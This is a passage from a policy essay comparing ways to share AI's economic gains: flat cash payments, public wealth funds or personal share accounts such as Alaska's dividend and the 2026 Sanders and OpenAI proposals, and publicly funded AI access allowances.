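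Many claimants then received a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions. The National Audit Office estimates that HMRC confirmed 38% of the cases as ineligible, while 59% proved eligible or dropped out after a payroll check. HMRC still expects the exercise to save £60 million. When HMRC resumed the exercise in March 2026, it gave people a month to reply before stopping their payments.

A flat AI payment would need some check of this kind, because people who emigrate often don't tell the benefits office. Britain's mistake was to stop payments before asking the recipients any questions.

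### Per adult or per household

Two people who share a home need less than twice as much as one person living alone, so a government might prefer to pay by household. A scale that Popova and colleagues use to compare households counts a second adult as half of the first. On that scale, a single adult would get $1,200 a year and a couple would get $1,800, instead of the $2,400 they would get if paid separately. Moving in together would cost a couple $600 a year, which would give them a reason to hide it and the government a reason to investigate their relationship.

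Paying each adult separately avoids this and puts money in each partner's own name, which matters if one of them controls the household's finances. But a lone parent with three children gets no more than an adult with none, unless the government adds a payment for children and finds out who looks after them.

The tax system can bring back questions about partners. Britain's charge on Child Benefit depends on the income of whichever partner earns more, so HMRC has to know who lives with whom to collect it. The charge starts at £60,000 and takes back the whole benefit above £80,000. Two parents who earn £59,000 each therefore keep all of the benefit, while a couple with a single income of £85,000 keeps none. This is hard to justify, because the second couple earns £33,000 less in total.

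### A fixed sum or a share of the pool

Suppose AI companies have a bad year and the pool shrinks from $12 billion to $8 billion. If the government has promised everyone $1,200, taxpayers have to cover the missing $4 billion. If it has promised everyone an equal share of the pool, each payment falls to $800. Alaska's oil dividend, which varies from year to year, is closer to an equal share.

Recipients can easily check an equal share by dividing the published pool by the published number of recipients. With equal shares, false claims also directly reduce everyone else's payment. If the pool were $12 billion, 100,000 fake accounts would reduce each real person's payment by about $12 a year.

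A fixed sum needs a rule for updating it. Linking it to consumer prices would preserve what it can buy, but if AI doubled national income, the payment's share of that income would halve. Linking it to wages, as some countries do with pensions, would be perverse because the payment would fall if AI pushed wages down. National income per person is a better index, since it can rise while wages fall and governments already publish it. AI profits would track AI's gains even more closely, but payments would then depend on how a few companies keep their accounts.

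| Choice | What the government has to know |
|---|---|
| Flat payment to each adult | Each adult's identity and residence, and whether she is alive |
| Flat payment to each household | All of that, plus who lives together as a couple |
| Means-tested payment | All of that, plus income and savings |
| Extra payment for children | Who looks after each child |
| Equal share of a pool | The size of the pool and the number of recipients |
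| Payment linked to AI profits | Companies' accounts |

### Checking the pool

Companies would also have to report enough for tax authorities to check that the pool is as large as it should be. Nayebi argues that these reports would need to separate out revenue from AI used in the country, payments for cloud computing and model use, royalties, and income recorded through related firms. Without such reports, a company could earn money from customers in one country and declare the profit in another.

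*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposes one detailed way to set the size of the pool. AI companies would sign a contract, before any of them becomes enormously profitable, promising to donate part of any extreme profits they later make. The paper argues that this promise would cost a company little because such profits seemed unlikely at the time. The amount owed would depend on how large a company's profits are compared with gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year.

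| Slice of annual profits, as a share of world product | Rate on that slice | Owed by a company with profits of 2% of world product |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | 0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | 0.9% × 1% = 0.009% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | 1% × 20% = 0.2% |
| Above 10% | 50% | 0 |
| **Total** | | **0.209% of world product** |

The rates are marginal, like income tax brackets, so each applies only to the profit inside its bracket. An example from O'Keefe and colleagues confirms this. A company makes $5 trillion in profit when world output is $268 trillion. It owes 1% of the $2.412 trillion in the second bracket, or $24.12 billion, and 20% of the $2.32 trillion above that, or $464 billion. The total is $488.12 billion, the figure they report.

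World product is now roughly $120 trillion a year, and the world has about 8.3 billion people. A company with profits of 2% of world product would make $2.4 trillion a year and owe about $251 billion, or about $30 per person. To give everyone $1,200 a year, a single company would need annual profits of almost $28 trillion, nearly a quarter of world product.

Companies could also reduce what they owe under this schedule by splitting up. If the company in the example split into two equal firms, each would make exactly 1% of world product and owe 0.009% of world product. Together they would pay about $22 billion, less than a tenth of what the single company owed. An auditor would have to know which firms belong together and what each one earned. O'Keefe and colleagues worry about contractual loopholes and strategic accounting, but leave the design of monitoring and enforcement for later work.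 They also leave open whether people should receive the money as cash.

### How much AI income a large payment would need

A national government can tax or own part of the AI industry without waiting for companies to volunteer. Nayebi asks how productive AI would have to become for the United States to fund $12,000 a year for every adult, which would cost about 11% of GDP. He uses that payment as a benchmark and doesn't recommend it.

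In his model, machines can do 42% of the tasks in the economy and people do the rest. AI makes machines more productive at their tasks by a factor γ, and as γ rises, more of the country's income goes to the owners of the machines. The government can afford the payment if

Θ × (1 − c) × R(γ) ≥ b

where R(γ) is the share of GDP that goes to those owners, c is the part of it that they spend on running AI and complying with regulations, Θ is the fraction of the remainder that the public captures through taxes or ownership, and b is the cost of the payment as a share of GDP.

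Nayebi sets Θ at 14.5%, based on what American companies actually pay in federal corporate tax, and c at 60%. He calculates that AI would have to make automation 5.6 times as productive as it is today to fund the payment. If the public received a third of AI income, 3.2 times would be enough. For a smaller payment costing 5% of GDP, these multiples fall to 3.3 and 1.9.

The 5.6 figure can't be right under the model's own budget condition. With Θ at 14.5% and c at 60%, the government collects 5.8 cents of each dollar that goes to the machines' owners. To collect 11% of GDP at that rate, it would need those owners to receive about 190% of GDP, which is impossible. No improvement in AI would pay for the $12,000 from this source alone. If the public captured a third, the government would collect 13.2 cents per dollar and could afford the payment once the owners received 83% of GDP, but that would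 leave very little for everyone who works.

This correction strengthens Nayebi's main conclusion that the public's share matters as much as the technology. It also shows how far the $1,200 in the running example falls short of a payment someone could live on.

### The OpenResearch trial

The trial Sam Altman backed is among the largest tests of what people do with regular cash. The University of Toronto's *Eva Vivalt leads landmark basic income study* reports that OpenAI supplied $24 million of the almost $40 million in payments. It also reports that research grants, some from US government agencies, paid for the design and analysis.

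*The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) studied low-income adults aged 21 to 40 who were randomly assigned to receive $1,000 a month or, in the comparison group, $50 a month. Their average household income had been about $29,900 in 2019, so the $1,000 payments raised it by about 40%.

Recipients worked one to two hours a week less than the comparison group, and their partners cut back by a similar amount. Recipients were also 3.9 percentage points less likely to be in the labor market. Excluding the payments, they earned about $1,800 a year less than the comparison group, although incomes rose in both groups during the trial. For each dollar received, the household's other income was about 29 cents lower. The trial paid recipients $11,400 a year more than the comparison group, so their households ended up roughly $8,100 a year better off.

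Altman wondered in 2016, according to CBS News, whether people with free money would play video games or create new things. Recipients mostly used the extra time for leisure. They were more interested in starting a business but no more likely to start one, and they didn't find better jobs. Vivalt and colleagues could rule out even small increases in time spent on childcare or looking for work.

Recipients spent most of the money on everyday consumption. United for Impact's *8-year study on guaranteed income programs publishes findings* lists an extra $67 a month on food, $52 on rent and $50 on transport. Parents spent more on their children and said they supervised them more closely, according to an abstract in *New Research* by Miller, one of the trial's investigators.

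Recipients reported greater well-being in the first year, but by the second they were no different from the comparison group. Vivalt and colleagues say stress and mental health followed the same pattern. Recipients also reported more disabilities that limited their work, possibly because they were getting more medical care.

These effects might be much smaller with $100 a month. Vivalt and colleagues point to a program in Chelsea, Massachusetts, that paid $400 a month for nine months, and another that gave new mothers $333 a month for six years. Researchers found no significant effect on employment in either.

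A trial of this size can't show what would happen if everyone got the money. A thousand recipients across two states are too few to affect rents or wages. Even if they had, the comparison group would have faced the same rents, so comparing the two groups would have missed the change. Other trials have the same limitation. The 19th (2024) counted more than 150 American programs since 2018 with just over 50,000 recipients, or about 330 per program on average.

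The participants also knew that the payments would end after three years, which gave them a reason to keep their jobs. Nobody's taxes went up to pay for the trial. And because it ran in an economy where people who wanted work could usually find it, the trial is weak evidence of how people would use cash if AI had made their skills worthless.

### Arguments for and against cash

A flat basic income is a poor way to compensate people for work that AI takes away, though supporters often describe it that way. A translator who loses a $45,000 salary gets the same $1,200 as a surgeon who has lost nothing. To match payments to losses, the government would have to work out what each person would have earned without AI, which nobody can observe. Flat cash is easier to defend as everyone's share of a common gain, with lost wages left to unemployment insurance, which already uses records of past earnings.

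The argument that cash lets people choose for themselves is stronger. Participants in the trial spent their money on many different things, and OpenResearch found that the money's effects depended on their circumstances. An official who chose one good for all of them would have chosen wrongly for many. But people can choose only among things that are for sale. Maria can put her $100 toward a lawyer but can't use it to get a clearer eviction notice from the court.

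One objection is that prices would rise and cancel out the payment. Whether they would depends on where the money comes from and what people buy with it. If a government taxes AI profits and pays out the proceeds, much of the money was already in the economy, and it now goes to people who spend more of it on food and rent. Farms and shops can supply more groceries fairly quickly, but in a town that builds few homes, tenants with an extra $100 a month may just bid against one another. If Maria's rent rose by $40 as a result, her landlord would get two-fifths of her share of AI gains. A government could test for this by starting the payment in some towns before others and comparing their rents.

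Critics also say that cash gives people no productive role. The trial partly supports this criticism, since recipients worked a little less and didn't take up much training or caregiving instead. But most people's working lives changed very little. If AI eliminates someone's job, withholding the payment wouldn't give her role back. She may still want something useful to do, and cash alone probably won't provide it.

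The most serious objection is that a government can cut the payment, even without announcing it, by not raising the amount as prices rise. Popova and colleagues describe how British governments froze benefit rates after the financial crisis, so that inflation reduced their value. The income at which families started repaying Child Benefit also stayed at £50,000 for eleven years while prices rose. Linking the payment to an index by law would make such cuts more visible, but a later parliament could repeal the law. Participants in the OpenResearch trial saved little of the money they received, so most had no investment from it to provide income after the payments stopped.

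## Giving people a share in AI companies or a public fund

A government could invest the $12 billion instead of handing it out, so that people receive an income from it in later years. It could keep the investments in a public wealth fund or divide them among citizens as universal basic capital.

### How each form works

Suppose the government adds $12 billion to a public fund every year. The fund buys shares that earn 5% a year after inflation, pays out 4% of its value and keeps the rest. In the first year it pays out $480 million, or $48 for each of ten million adults. The payment grows with the fund, reaching $1,057 in the twentieth year and passing the $1,200 cash payment in the twenty-third. The government could then stop adding money and the payments would continue. But a woman who is 70 when the fund opens would probably receive less from it than from the cash payments, and the government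 would have to justify that to her.

With universal basic capital, the government opens an account for Maria and puts $1,200 of shares in it, and an administrator records her as the owner. She receives any dividends, may be able to vote as a shareholder, and can leave the shares to her heirs. If the companies pay dividends of 1.5% a year, she gets $18 a year. Most of the return comes from rising share prices, and she can spend that part only by selling shares.

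Berggruen and Gardels's *Universal Basic Capital* argues for personal accounts and describes Australia's compulsory retirement savings, now nearly $4.2 trillion, as perhaps the best existing example. Australians build up these savings through their jobs, so a similar scheme would do little for people who lost their jobs to AI. Berggruen and Gardels therefore want the state to make the first deposit. America's Trump Accounts do this with $1,000 for eligible children, who can't withdraw it until they are 18. Families may add up to $5,000 a year. At a 5% return, a child would have about $2,400 at 18 if the family added nothing and about $143,000 if it added the maximum every year.

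### Who controls the capital

Trammell and Ho rank the main schemes by how much control each would give people over the capital that produces the income. Philanthropy gives them none, because the owners decide whether to donate. Under a basic income, people have control only through the government they elect, which can tax and regulate companies that operate in the country. A public fund adds a shareholder's powers, and it keeps collecting dividends if a company moves abroad. Universal basic capital gives people the votes and dividends directly. As an extreme illustration, Trammell and Ho imagine giving each citizen a switch that could shut down or destroy some of the machines, which they admit sounds cartoonish.

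The order isn't strict. As they point out, a public fund that votes as one large shareholder might influence a company more than millions of people with a few shares each would.

Control matters because of a worry that if machines did all the work, their owners might stop supporting everyone else. After the Industrial Revolution, workers won the vote and the welfare state partly because employers needed them. They lived close together in cities, many of them could read, and they could strike. A strike would threaten nobody if employers no longer needed workers. As a counterexample, Trammell and Ho cite the support that rich countries already give to elderly, disabled and destitute people.

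These groups haven't fared equally well, though. Retired people vote in large numbers, and most workers expect to join them one day. Working-age claimants have neither advantage, and Britain's benefit freezes fell mostly on them while the state pension kept rising. The record therefore supports Trammell and Ho best for groups that most voters expect to join. If AI made most people unemployable, recipients would be a majority, and their votes would protect their payments for as long as elections decided who governed.

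If elections stopped doing that, shares might not help much, because owners also depend on a state to enforce their claims. Argentina took over private pension accounts in 2008, and Hungary did much the same in 2010. The Sanders bill would take half of the existing owners' stock, and a later Congress could pass a law that did the same to citizens' shares. Ownership has a clearer advantage if a company leaves the country, because shareholders keep their claim on its dividends even when the government can no longer tax its profits.

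### Alaska's dividend

Alaska began saving part of its oil revenue in a Permanent Fund in the 1970s and has paid residents a dividend every year since 1982. The fund had more than $89 billion in 2026 and paid each recipient $1,000 in 2025, according to a summary of the Sanders bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*.

State law contains a formula for the dividend. Officials add up the fund's income over five years, take 21% of the total, halve it, subtract some costs and divide the rest among eligible residents. If the fund earned $4 billion a year, the five-year total would be $20 billion. Taking 21% of that gives $4.2 billion, and half of that is $2.1 billion, or $3,500 each for 600,000 people before costs. Because the formula uses five years of income, one bad year can't wipe out the payment.

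Alaska's politicians stopped following the formula in 2016. Oil prices had fallen, the state was short of money, and Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of that year's dividend, leaving $1,022 per person. The state's supreme court ruled in 2017 that the legislature has to approve the money each year, whatever the formula produces. The legislature now draws about 5% of the fund's average value annually and argues over how to divide it between dividends and public services. The dividend was $3,284 per person in 2022 and $1,000 in 2025. The first dividend, in 1982, was also $1,000, but it bought more than three times as much.

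The state constitution protects the fund's principal but not the dividend. That protection has kept the fund large, but a fund can grow for decades while its payments shrink. Residents can at least see the cut by comparing what they received with what the formula would have paid.

Alaska also has to check where people live. An applicant must have been a resident for the whole previous calendar year and intend to stay. Anyone who was away for more than 180 days usually loses that year's dividend, unless they left for a reason the law allows, such as study or military service.

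The dividend shows what happens when a whole population receives money, which the OpenResearch trial could not show. Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu, in *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (2022), compared Alaska with a weighted mix of other states that had resembled it before 1982. They found no fall in employment, though the share of people working part-time rose by 1.8 percentage points. Employment may have held up because Alaskans spent their dividends at local businesses, which then hired more workers. Matthew Berman and Random Reamey, in *Permanent Fund Dividends and Poverty in Alaska* (2016), estimated that the dividend kept 15,000 to 25,000 people a year above the poverty line. These results come from payments of one or two thousand dollars a year in an economy that still needed workers.

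### The proposals of 2026

OpenAI's fund would have a broader source of income than Alaska's. In a passage quoted in Gardels's *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age*, the company suggests holding "diversified, long-term assets" in both AI companies and the firms that adopt their products. This would protect people if competition drove down AI companies' profits and the gains went to their customers. Altman's 2.5% tax could supply the assets. Gardels explains that large companies would owe the tax each year on their market value and could pay it in shares. A fund that kept every share would own about 22% of each company after ten years and half after about 27.

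The Sanders bill would take half at once from every company with at least $200 million a year in AI-related sales, including sales from data centers and advanced robotics. Seven commissioners, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would run the fund. It would pay the Treasury 5% of its market value each year. If the fund were worth $7 trillion, as the bill estimates, it would pay $350 billion a year, or about $1,030 for each of roughly 340 million Americans. The promised $1,000 per person would therefore use almost all of the money, leaving little for the health care, education and housing that the bill also lists.

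The fund would need that $350 billion in cash, but fast-growing AI companies tend to reinvest their money instead of paying dividends. If the commissioners raised it all by selling shares, the public's 50% stake would shrink to about 30% in ten years. Sen. Bernie Sanders's office argues that if AI companies lost value, they would bear the losses, not the federal government. The government would lose no money of its own, but if the shares halved in value, each person's payment would fall to about $515.

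The Trump administration has discussed a voluntary version. Trump told reporters on June 5 that a public stake would make Americans "a partnership in this revolution" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*). Fortune (2026) described talks about companies giving up shares, with the returns possibly paid to all households as dividends. A person familiar with the talks told Semafor that Altman had in mind a cross between Alaska's fund and Trump Accounts. According to Fortune, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick supported a sovereign wealth fund, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put the equity into Trump Accounts.

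A small stake wouldn't pay much. The 5% of OpenAI under discussion would be worth about $43 billion at the $852 billion valuation that the *FT* (2026) reported. If a fund paid out 5% of that stake's value each year, every American would get about $6 a year from it, though the arrangement would also involve similar stakes in other American AI companies.

James Talarico, the Democratic nominee in the 2026 Senate race in Texas, promised an "AI dividend" under which every citizen would own a piece of the AI companies. In *Texas Senate Nominee James Talarico Puts an "AI Dividend" at the Center*, Knight (2026) reports that the dividend would give people a share of the profits. The government could pay people a share of the profits without making them owners.

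In *A Piece of the Machine*, the British Labour MP Liam Byrne (2026) proposes a permanent National AI Dividend Fund. It would take a share of a company's gains in return for public money, infrastructure, data or other scarce assets that helped the company succeed. Grid connections for data centers are one example of a scarce asset, and Byrne notes that firms such as Microsoft have been offered connection dates as late as 2033. He hopes that a visible return would reduce public hostility to AI. In a May poll he cites, 7% of the public expected people across society to share the benefits fairly.

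Despite its name, Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund belongs under philanthropy in Trammell and Ho's ordering. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) describes it as a wholly owned company that might make large donations to nonprofits or "direct distributions to specific populations". *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) calculates that the fund's 846.8 million shares, which gained a public price when Anthropic listed on the stock market in November, were worth about $74 billion on November 23. Anthropic had then announced no timetable for paying anything out. Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026) quotes passages from the company's stock market filing under which Anthropic's board decides who gets the money until it approves another arrangement. The board may also add up to 2% of the company to the fund each time the share price rises another 50%. Experts told ABC News,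 in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), that Anthropic has wide leeway in how it measures its benefit to society. Citizens therefore could not claim that the fund owed them a particular sum.

| Proposal | Where the assets would come from | Place in the ordering |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's public wealth fund | For governments and AI companies to work out | Public fund |
| Sanders bill | Half the stock of large AI companies, by law | Public fund with votes |
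| Federal stake | Shares that companies give voluntarily | Public fund or personal capital |
| Talarico's AI dividend | AI companies' profits | Unclear: he promises both ownership and checks |
| Byrne's British fund | Gains that public assets help to create | Public fund |
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | 5% of Anthropic's shares, already contributed | Philanthropy |

### Votes, sales and prices

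Owning half of a company doesn't always bring half the votes. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a single share that has 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters and no claim on profits, held by a company that the founders control. A public fund that owned half of Anthropic's ordinary voting shares would therefore have about a quarter of the votes on those matters. A separate trust chooses most of the directors. The Public Benefit Fund's own shares have no votes, according to Token Runner. A government can also agree to limit how it votes. When the United States took a 9.9% stake in the chipmaker Intel, it agreed to vote with the board on most matters.

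More control creates a conflict of interest, one of the problems that *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) raises. The government would regulate companies whose share prices determined how much it could pay voters. Under the Sanders bill, the commissioners would have to promote both public safety and the fund's solvency. If they blocked a dangerous AI model and the fund lost a tenth of its value, every American would lose about $100 a year and would know to blame the commissioners.

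If people own shares personally, the government also has to decide whether they may sell them. Russia gave almost every citizen a tradable privatization voucher in 1992, and many people soon sold theirs cheaply. Poor owners often have good reasons to sell early. Berggruen and Gardels cite a survey in which half of Americans had less than $500 in savings, so a broken car might force a sale. If Maria can't sell, she may have to borrow at a high interest rate even though she has $1,200 in her account.

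A ban on selling would also fail if people could use their shares as security for loans, because lenders would take the shares of anyone who couldn't repay. Trammell and Ho note that American law already prevents people from borrowing against future Social Security payments. A permanent ban can work, at least in some communities. In 1971 Congress gave Alaska Natives shares in new corporations and barred them from selling. Shareholders later gained the power to lift the ban, but the corporations have generally kept it. Another option is to let Maria sell only to the public fund, at a published price. She could then pay for the repair without adding to a rich investor's holdings.

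Unlisted companies have no daily share price, but a government can take 5% of their shares without one. It does need to estimate their value if it taxes only companies above a certain value, promises to pay out a percentage of the fund's value, or lets people sell their shares. The estimate is usually based on the price investors paid most recently. That price can overstate what ordinary shares are worth, because those investors often get protections that ordinary shareholders lack, such as the right to be repaid first.

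Even a market price may be a poor basis for a yearly payment. Anthropic's closing share price fell from $97.17 on the first day of trading to $87.64 two trading days later, which cut the value of its fund's stake by about $8 billion. Alaska reduces the effect of such swings by averaging over several years.

The Sanders bill would make companies that do more than AI separate their AI operations within 90 days, so that the public would own half of those operations and nothing else. Someone would have to decide whether a search engine that runs on AI counts as an AI operation, and that decision could be worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Critics quoted by The Center Square expect the bill to drive companies abroad. Its rules against this cover a company that moves but keeps its American managers or most of its shareholders, but they wouldn't stop investors from backing a foreign rival instead.

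### What someone would have to verify

Almost everything auditors have to check is about institutions. They need the companies' accounts and share registers, the fund's list of holdings, and a single register of the people entitled to payments. Equal dividends require no more information about recipients than flat cash payments. Personal accounts require slightly more, because the register must also record sales and inheritances.

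The United States doesn't yet publish these records for the stakes it already holds. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes*, found 30 deals spread across at least four agencies with no combined list. Private companies in the portfolio file nothing with the securities regulator. The stake in Intel grew from $8.9 billion to $42 billion without appearing in any budget document, because the budget rules treat a share purchase as spending and provide little way to record returns. The most complete public list comes from a think tank, the Council on Foreign Relations. Congress did better in 2008, when it gave its $700 billion rescue fund its own inspector general, who reported every quarter.

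Proper records would reveal the main failures early. The list of holdings would show whether a few AI companies made up most of the fund, so that one bad product or lawsuit could cut everyone's payment. A gap between the dividend formula and the actual payment would show that politicians had diverted money meant for dividends, as it does in Alaska. For personal accounts, the warning sign would be heavy selling in the first year by people in poor neighborhoods. The register's operator could publish sales totals by area without naming anyone.

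### Does the public deserve a royalty?

Many supporters of public ownership argue that AI companies owe the public for the material they used. Sanders argues in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies* that AI "is built on the collective knowledge of humanity", so its wealth must benefit humanity. Talarico said that if companies used "our collective intellectual property, then we want our royalty checks".

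A royalty normally goes to the owner of a particular work, so a true royalty would mean unequal shares. A novelist would get more than someone who had posted a few restaurant reviews, and a person who had never written anything online would get nothing. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors and publishers, not the general public, $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per book, to settle a lawsuit over pirated copies.

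Extending such payments to everyone would require measuring how much each person's writing improved a model. Removing one person's posts from the training data would change almost nothing, even though there would be no model without everyone's posts. By this measure, most contributions are worth about zero, and most of the model's value can't be credited to any individual. Tracing who wrote what would also mean searching through people's online activity. In *Zobel v. Williams* (1982), the US Supreme Court struck down Alaska's plan to pay longer-standing residents more, partly as a reward for their past contributions to the state.

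The argument is stronger if knowledge is a common inheritance. Much of what AI models learned came from people who are now dead or from publicly funded research, and nobody alive has a better claim to it than anyone else. This supports equal shares but doesn't establish how large they should be, because engineers' work, chips and investors' money also went into the models. Drug companies also rely on inherited knowledge, including centuries of chemistry, so the argument may support a general tax on profits better than a claim on AI companies alone.

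The comparison with Alaska's oil is also weaker than it looks. The state owned the oil, and once a company sells a barrel, it is gone, whereas a library book is still on the shelf after a model has trained on a copy. Byrne's proposal is closer to the oil case, because a grid connection that goes to a data center isn't available to a factory or new houses. The public can reasonably charge for the connection, though perhaps not much.

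California has studied charging for data through a 1% tax, which Berggruen and Gardels describe. It would apply to companies' California revenue from activities that depend on personal data, such as targeted advertising. Based on 2021 figures, the tax would have raised $434 million a year, or about $11 per Californian. Berggruen and Gardels expect it would raise much more now.

If AI draws on the knowledge of humanity, the inheritance argument also supports paying people outside America. Dividing $350 billion a year among 8.3 billion people would give each about $42, but the Sanders bill would pay only people in America. Congress could defend that limit by pointing to the American courts, power lines and research grants that the companies rely on. It would then be charging for those services, and a programmer in Bangalore whose code helped train the models would still have the same claim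 to a royalty.

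## Giving people AI access: choosing the unit and the rules

A new public fund might pay Maria $48 in its first year, which won't help her much with an eviction notice. Her government could buy her AI access right away. Spending $20 a month on each of ten million adults would cost $2.4 billion a year, a fifth of the $12 billion pool, and leave $80 a month per adult for something else. But "$20 of AI" can mean several things, and a promise that looks generous this year may be worth very little in two years.

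### What $20 a month buys

The most literal kind of compute access is time on a chip. Suppose a cloud company rents out Nvidia's B200, a powerful AI chip, for $4 an hour, so $20 buys five hours. *'AI for everyone' gov't initiative faces feasibility questions* (Nam, 2026) cites Nvidia tests in which one B200 produced about 10,000 tokens a second while running Llama 3.3, a medium-sized model. At that speed, five hours would produce 180 million tokens. But the chip reaches that speed by serving many people at once, about 200 if each gets 50 tokens a second. If Maria had the chip to herself and received one answer at a time at 50 tokens a second, she would get 900,000 tokens and use only 0.5% of the chip's capacity. She would also have to install and run the model herself.

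If the government buys tokens instead, a company runs the chips and shares them among its customers. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it charged $10 per million output tokens for the full model and $0.40 for the smallest version. At those prices, $20 buys two million tokens from the full model or 50 million from the smallest. Nam assumes that an average answer takes 500 tokens, so even two million would cover 4,000 answers, far more than most people would read in a month. AI agents, which work through long tasks on their own, can use two million tokens much faster.

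The government could also give Maria a $20 credit and let her decide how to split it between expensive and cheap models. Or it could buy her a subscription such as ChatGPT Plus, which costs about $20 a month in the United States. A subscription is easy to understand, but the company decides how much use it includes and which models it covers, and can change both.

The last option is to guarantee a level of model performance. For example, the government could promise Maria an AI model that correctly answers at least 95% of a published set of questions about tenancy law. Companies don't sell AI by performance level, so the government would have to test models and buy from the cheapest provider whose model passed.

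| Unit | What $20 a month buys | Main risk for the recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Chip time | 5 hours on a B200, if the rent is $4 an hour | She can't use most of it by herself |
| Tokens | 2 million from GPT-5 or 50 million from its smallest version, at August 2025 prices | The provider substitutes a weaker model |
| Dollar credit | Any mix of models | Prices rise |
| Subscription | One month of ChatGPT Plus | The company tightens its limits |
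| Performance level | As much use as the cheapest passing model allows | The test doesn't cover what she needs |

### How a fixed allowance changes in value

OpenAI told the US government in March 2025 that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months. If prices kept falling that fast, a $20 credit that bought two million tokens at the start would buy 20 million from an equally good model after one year and 200 million after two. If the government instead promised each person two million tokens from the original model, the cost of providing them would fall from $20 to $2 after one year and 20 cents after two, even though no one's token allowance had been cut.

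OpenAI's evidence for the tenfold figure doesn't match its own price lists. It cites a 150-fold fall in the price per token between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024, but the listed price of output fell only fourfold, from $60 to $15 per million tokens. A fall of 100 to 200 times matches GPT-4o mini, a smaller and weaker model released the same summer. Whether GPT-4o mini offered "a given level" of AI depends on the task, so any law that tied an allowance to falling prices would have to specify a test for that level.

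Prices for the newest models can also rise while the performance that older models offered gets cheaper. Frazier notes that providers have been raising token prices and that the largest American companies are paying them anyway. A fixed dollar credit would then buy less of the best AI each year, though more of the less capable AI.

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain how both can happen at once. They describe how money turns into model performance in two steps:

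p = f_a(f_h(i))

Here i is the number of dollars someone invests in computing. The function f_h converts dollars into computing operations and improves as chips get cheaper, while f_a converts operations into performance, p, and improves as programmers find better methods. When either function improves, a given level of performance costs less, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. Training a model to recognize images with 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The improvements also let every investor get higher performance for the same money, which they call the performance effect. The biggest spenders stay ahead as long as higher performance is still possible and useful.

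Their model covers the cost of training AI, not of using it. Use is more equal in that Maria can send a question to the same model as her landlord's law firm and get an equally good answer. But the firm can buy far more use, such as agents that search every local eviction ruling and draft 50 versions of an argument. Suppose the firm spends $20,000 a month and Maria has $20. If the cost of a given amount of help falls tenfold a year, in three years her $20 will buy as much help as the firm's $20,000 buys today, but the firm's $20,000 will then buy a thousand times more than it does now.

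Whether that matters depends on the task. Pilz and colleagues point out that some tasks have a ceiling, beyond which better performance adds almost nothing. Working out the deadline on an eviction notice is one, because a better model can't improve on the right date. In other tasks the reward goes to whoever does better than an opponent, and Pilz and colleagues give arguing in court as an example. A small fixed allowance could therefore be enough for Maria to reply on time and still leave her outmatched at a contested hearing.

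Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, is more optimistic about AI's effect on courts. In Meta's August 2026 essay *The Future is for Everyone*, he argues that if only one person had a "superintelligent lawyer", she would win cases she deserved to lose, but if everyone had one, courts would be fairer than they are today. A $20 allowance would give everybody some access but leave some people with much more, a situation that PPC Land notes he doesn't discuss.

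### Four proposed designs

Altman's slice of GPT-7 would be a share of a machine's total capacity, so the amount each person received would depend on that capacity. If a million B200 chips ran a model the size of Llama 3.3, and 8.3 billion people split the output equally, each person would get about 104,000 tokens a day. A larger model would give them fewer. If the right covered only GPT-7, it would also lose much of its value when a better model came out. Slashdot quotes Altman as introducing the idea by saying that money "is not going to go solve all the problems". That reason fits poorly with letting people resell their slices, because those who sold would have money instead of computing access.

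Under Frazier's Token Floor, Maria would choose a certified model "the way she chooses her bank". But a dollar is worth the same at every bank, while a token from GPT-5 cost 25 times as much as one from its smallest version. If everyone got two million tokens to use on any model, most people would sensibly pick the best one. The Treasury would then pay $20 for someone whose questions a small model could have answered for 80 cents. It could deduct more from her allocation for each token from an expensive model, but the allocation would then effectively be a dollar credit.

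How the Treasury pays providers would also affect the service. A company paid per token would profit from long-winded answers, while one paid a flat fee per user would profit from short answers and cheap models. Letting people choose their provider, as Frazier proposes, would limit both problems if people could tell when an answer was padded or poor.

OpenAI's "Right to AI" is the least specific of the four. Chris Lehane, then the company's head of policy, set it out in a Semafor essay, *To get AI right, it should be a right* (2025). He calls for a free baseline for everyone, training in how to use AI, and the freedom to move one's data and preferences to a competitor. He excludes "unmediated access to the most advanced frontier systems" from the right and points out that most of OpenAI's users already have free access. OpenAI could therefore claim to be meeting much of the obligation already.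 But a free service that a company can withdraw isn't a right in the usual sense, because no one has a duty to keep providing it.

OpenAI's 2026 plan is similar. *The Social Contract OpenAI Wrote Without You* describes it as "universal access to ordinary AI" with narrow controls on the most powerful systems. Tech Policy Press compares the plan with a California bill that would have created CalCompute, a public computing cluster for startups, researchers and community groups. OpenAI lobbied the governor to veto the bill, and he did. The bill also contained safety rules for AI developers, so OpenAI's opposition doesn't show that it objected to the cluster.

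Meta would offer free versions to billions of people and sell additional compute through a "dynamic auction mechanism". Zuckerberg says the auction would guarantee the lowest possible price and direct capacity to what people "collectively find most valuable". An auction directs capacity to what people value most only if they all have similar amounts to spend. Suppose there is room for one more request on a busy evening. Maria, who could lose her home, can afford to bid $10, and an advertising agency that wants another draft of a slogan bids $15. The agency wins, although Maria needs the capacity far more.

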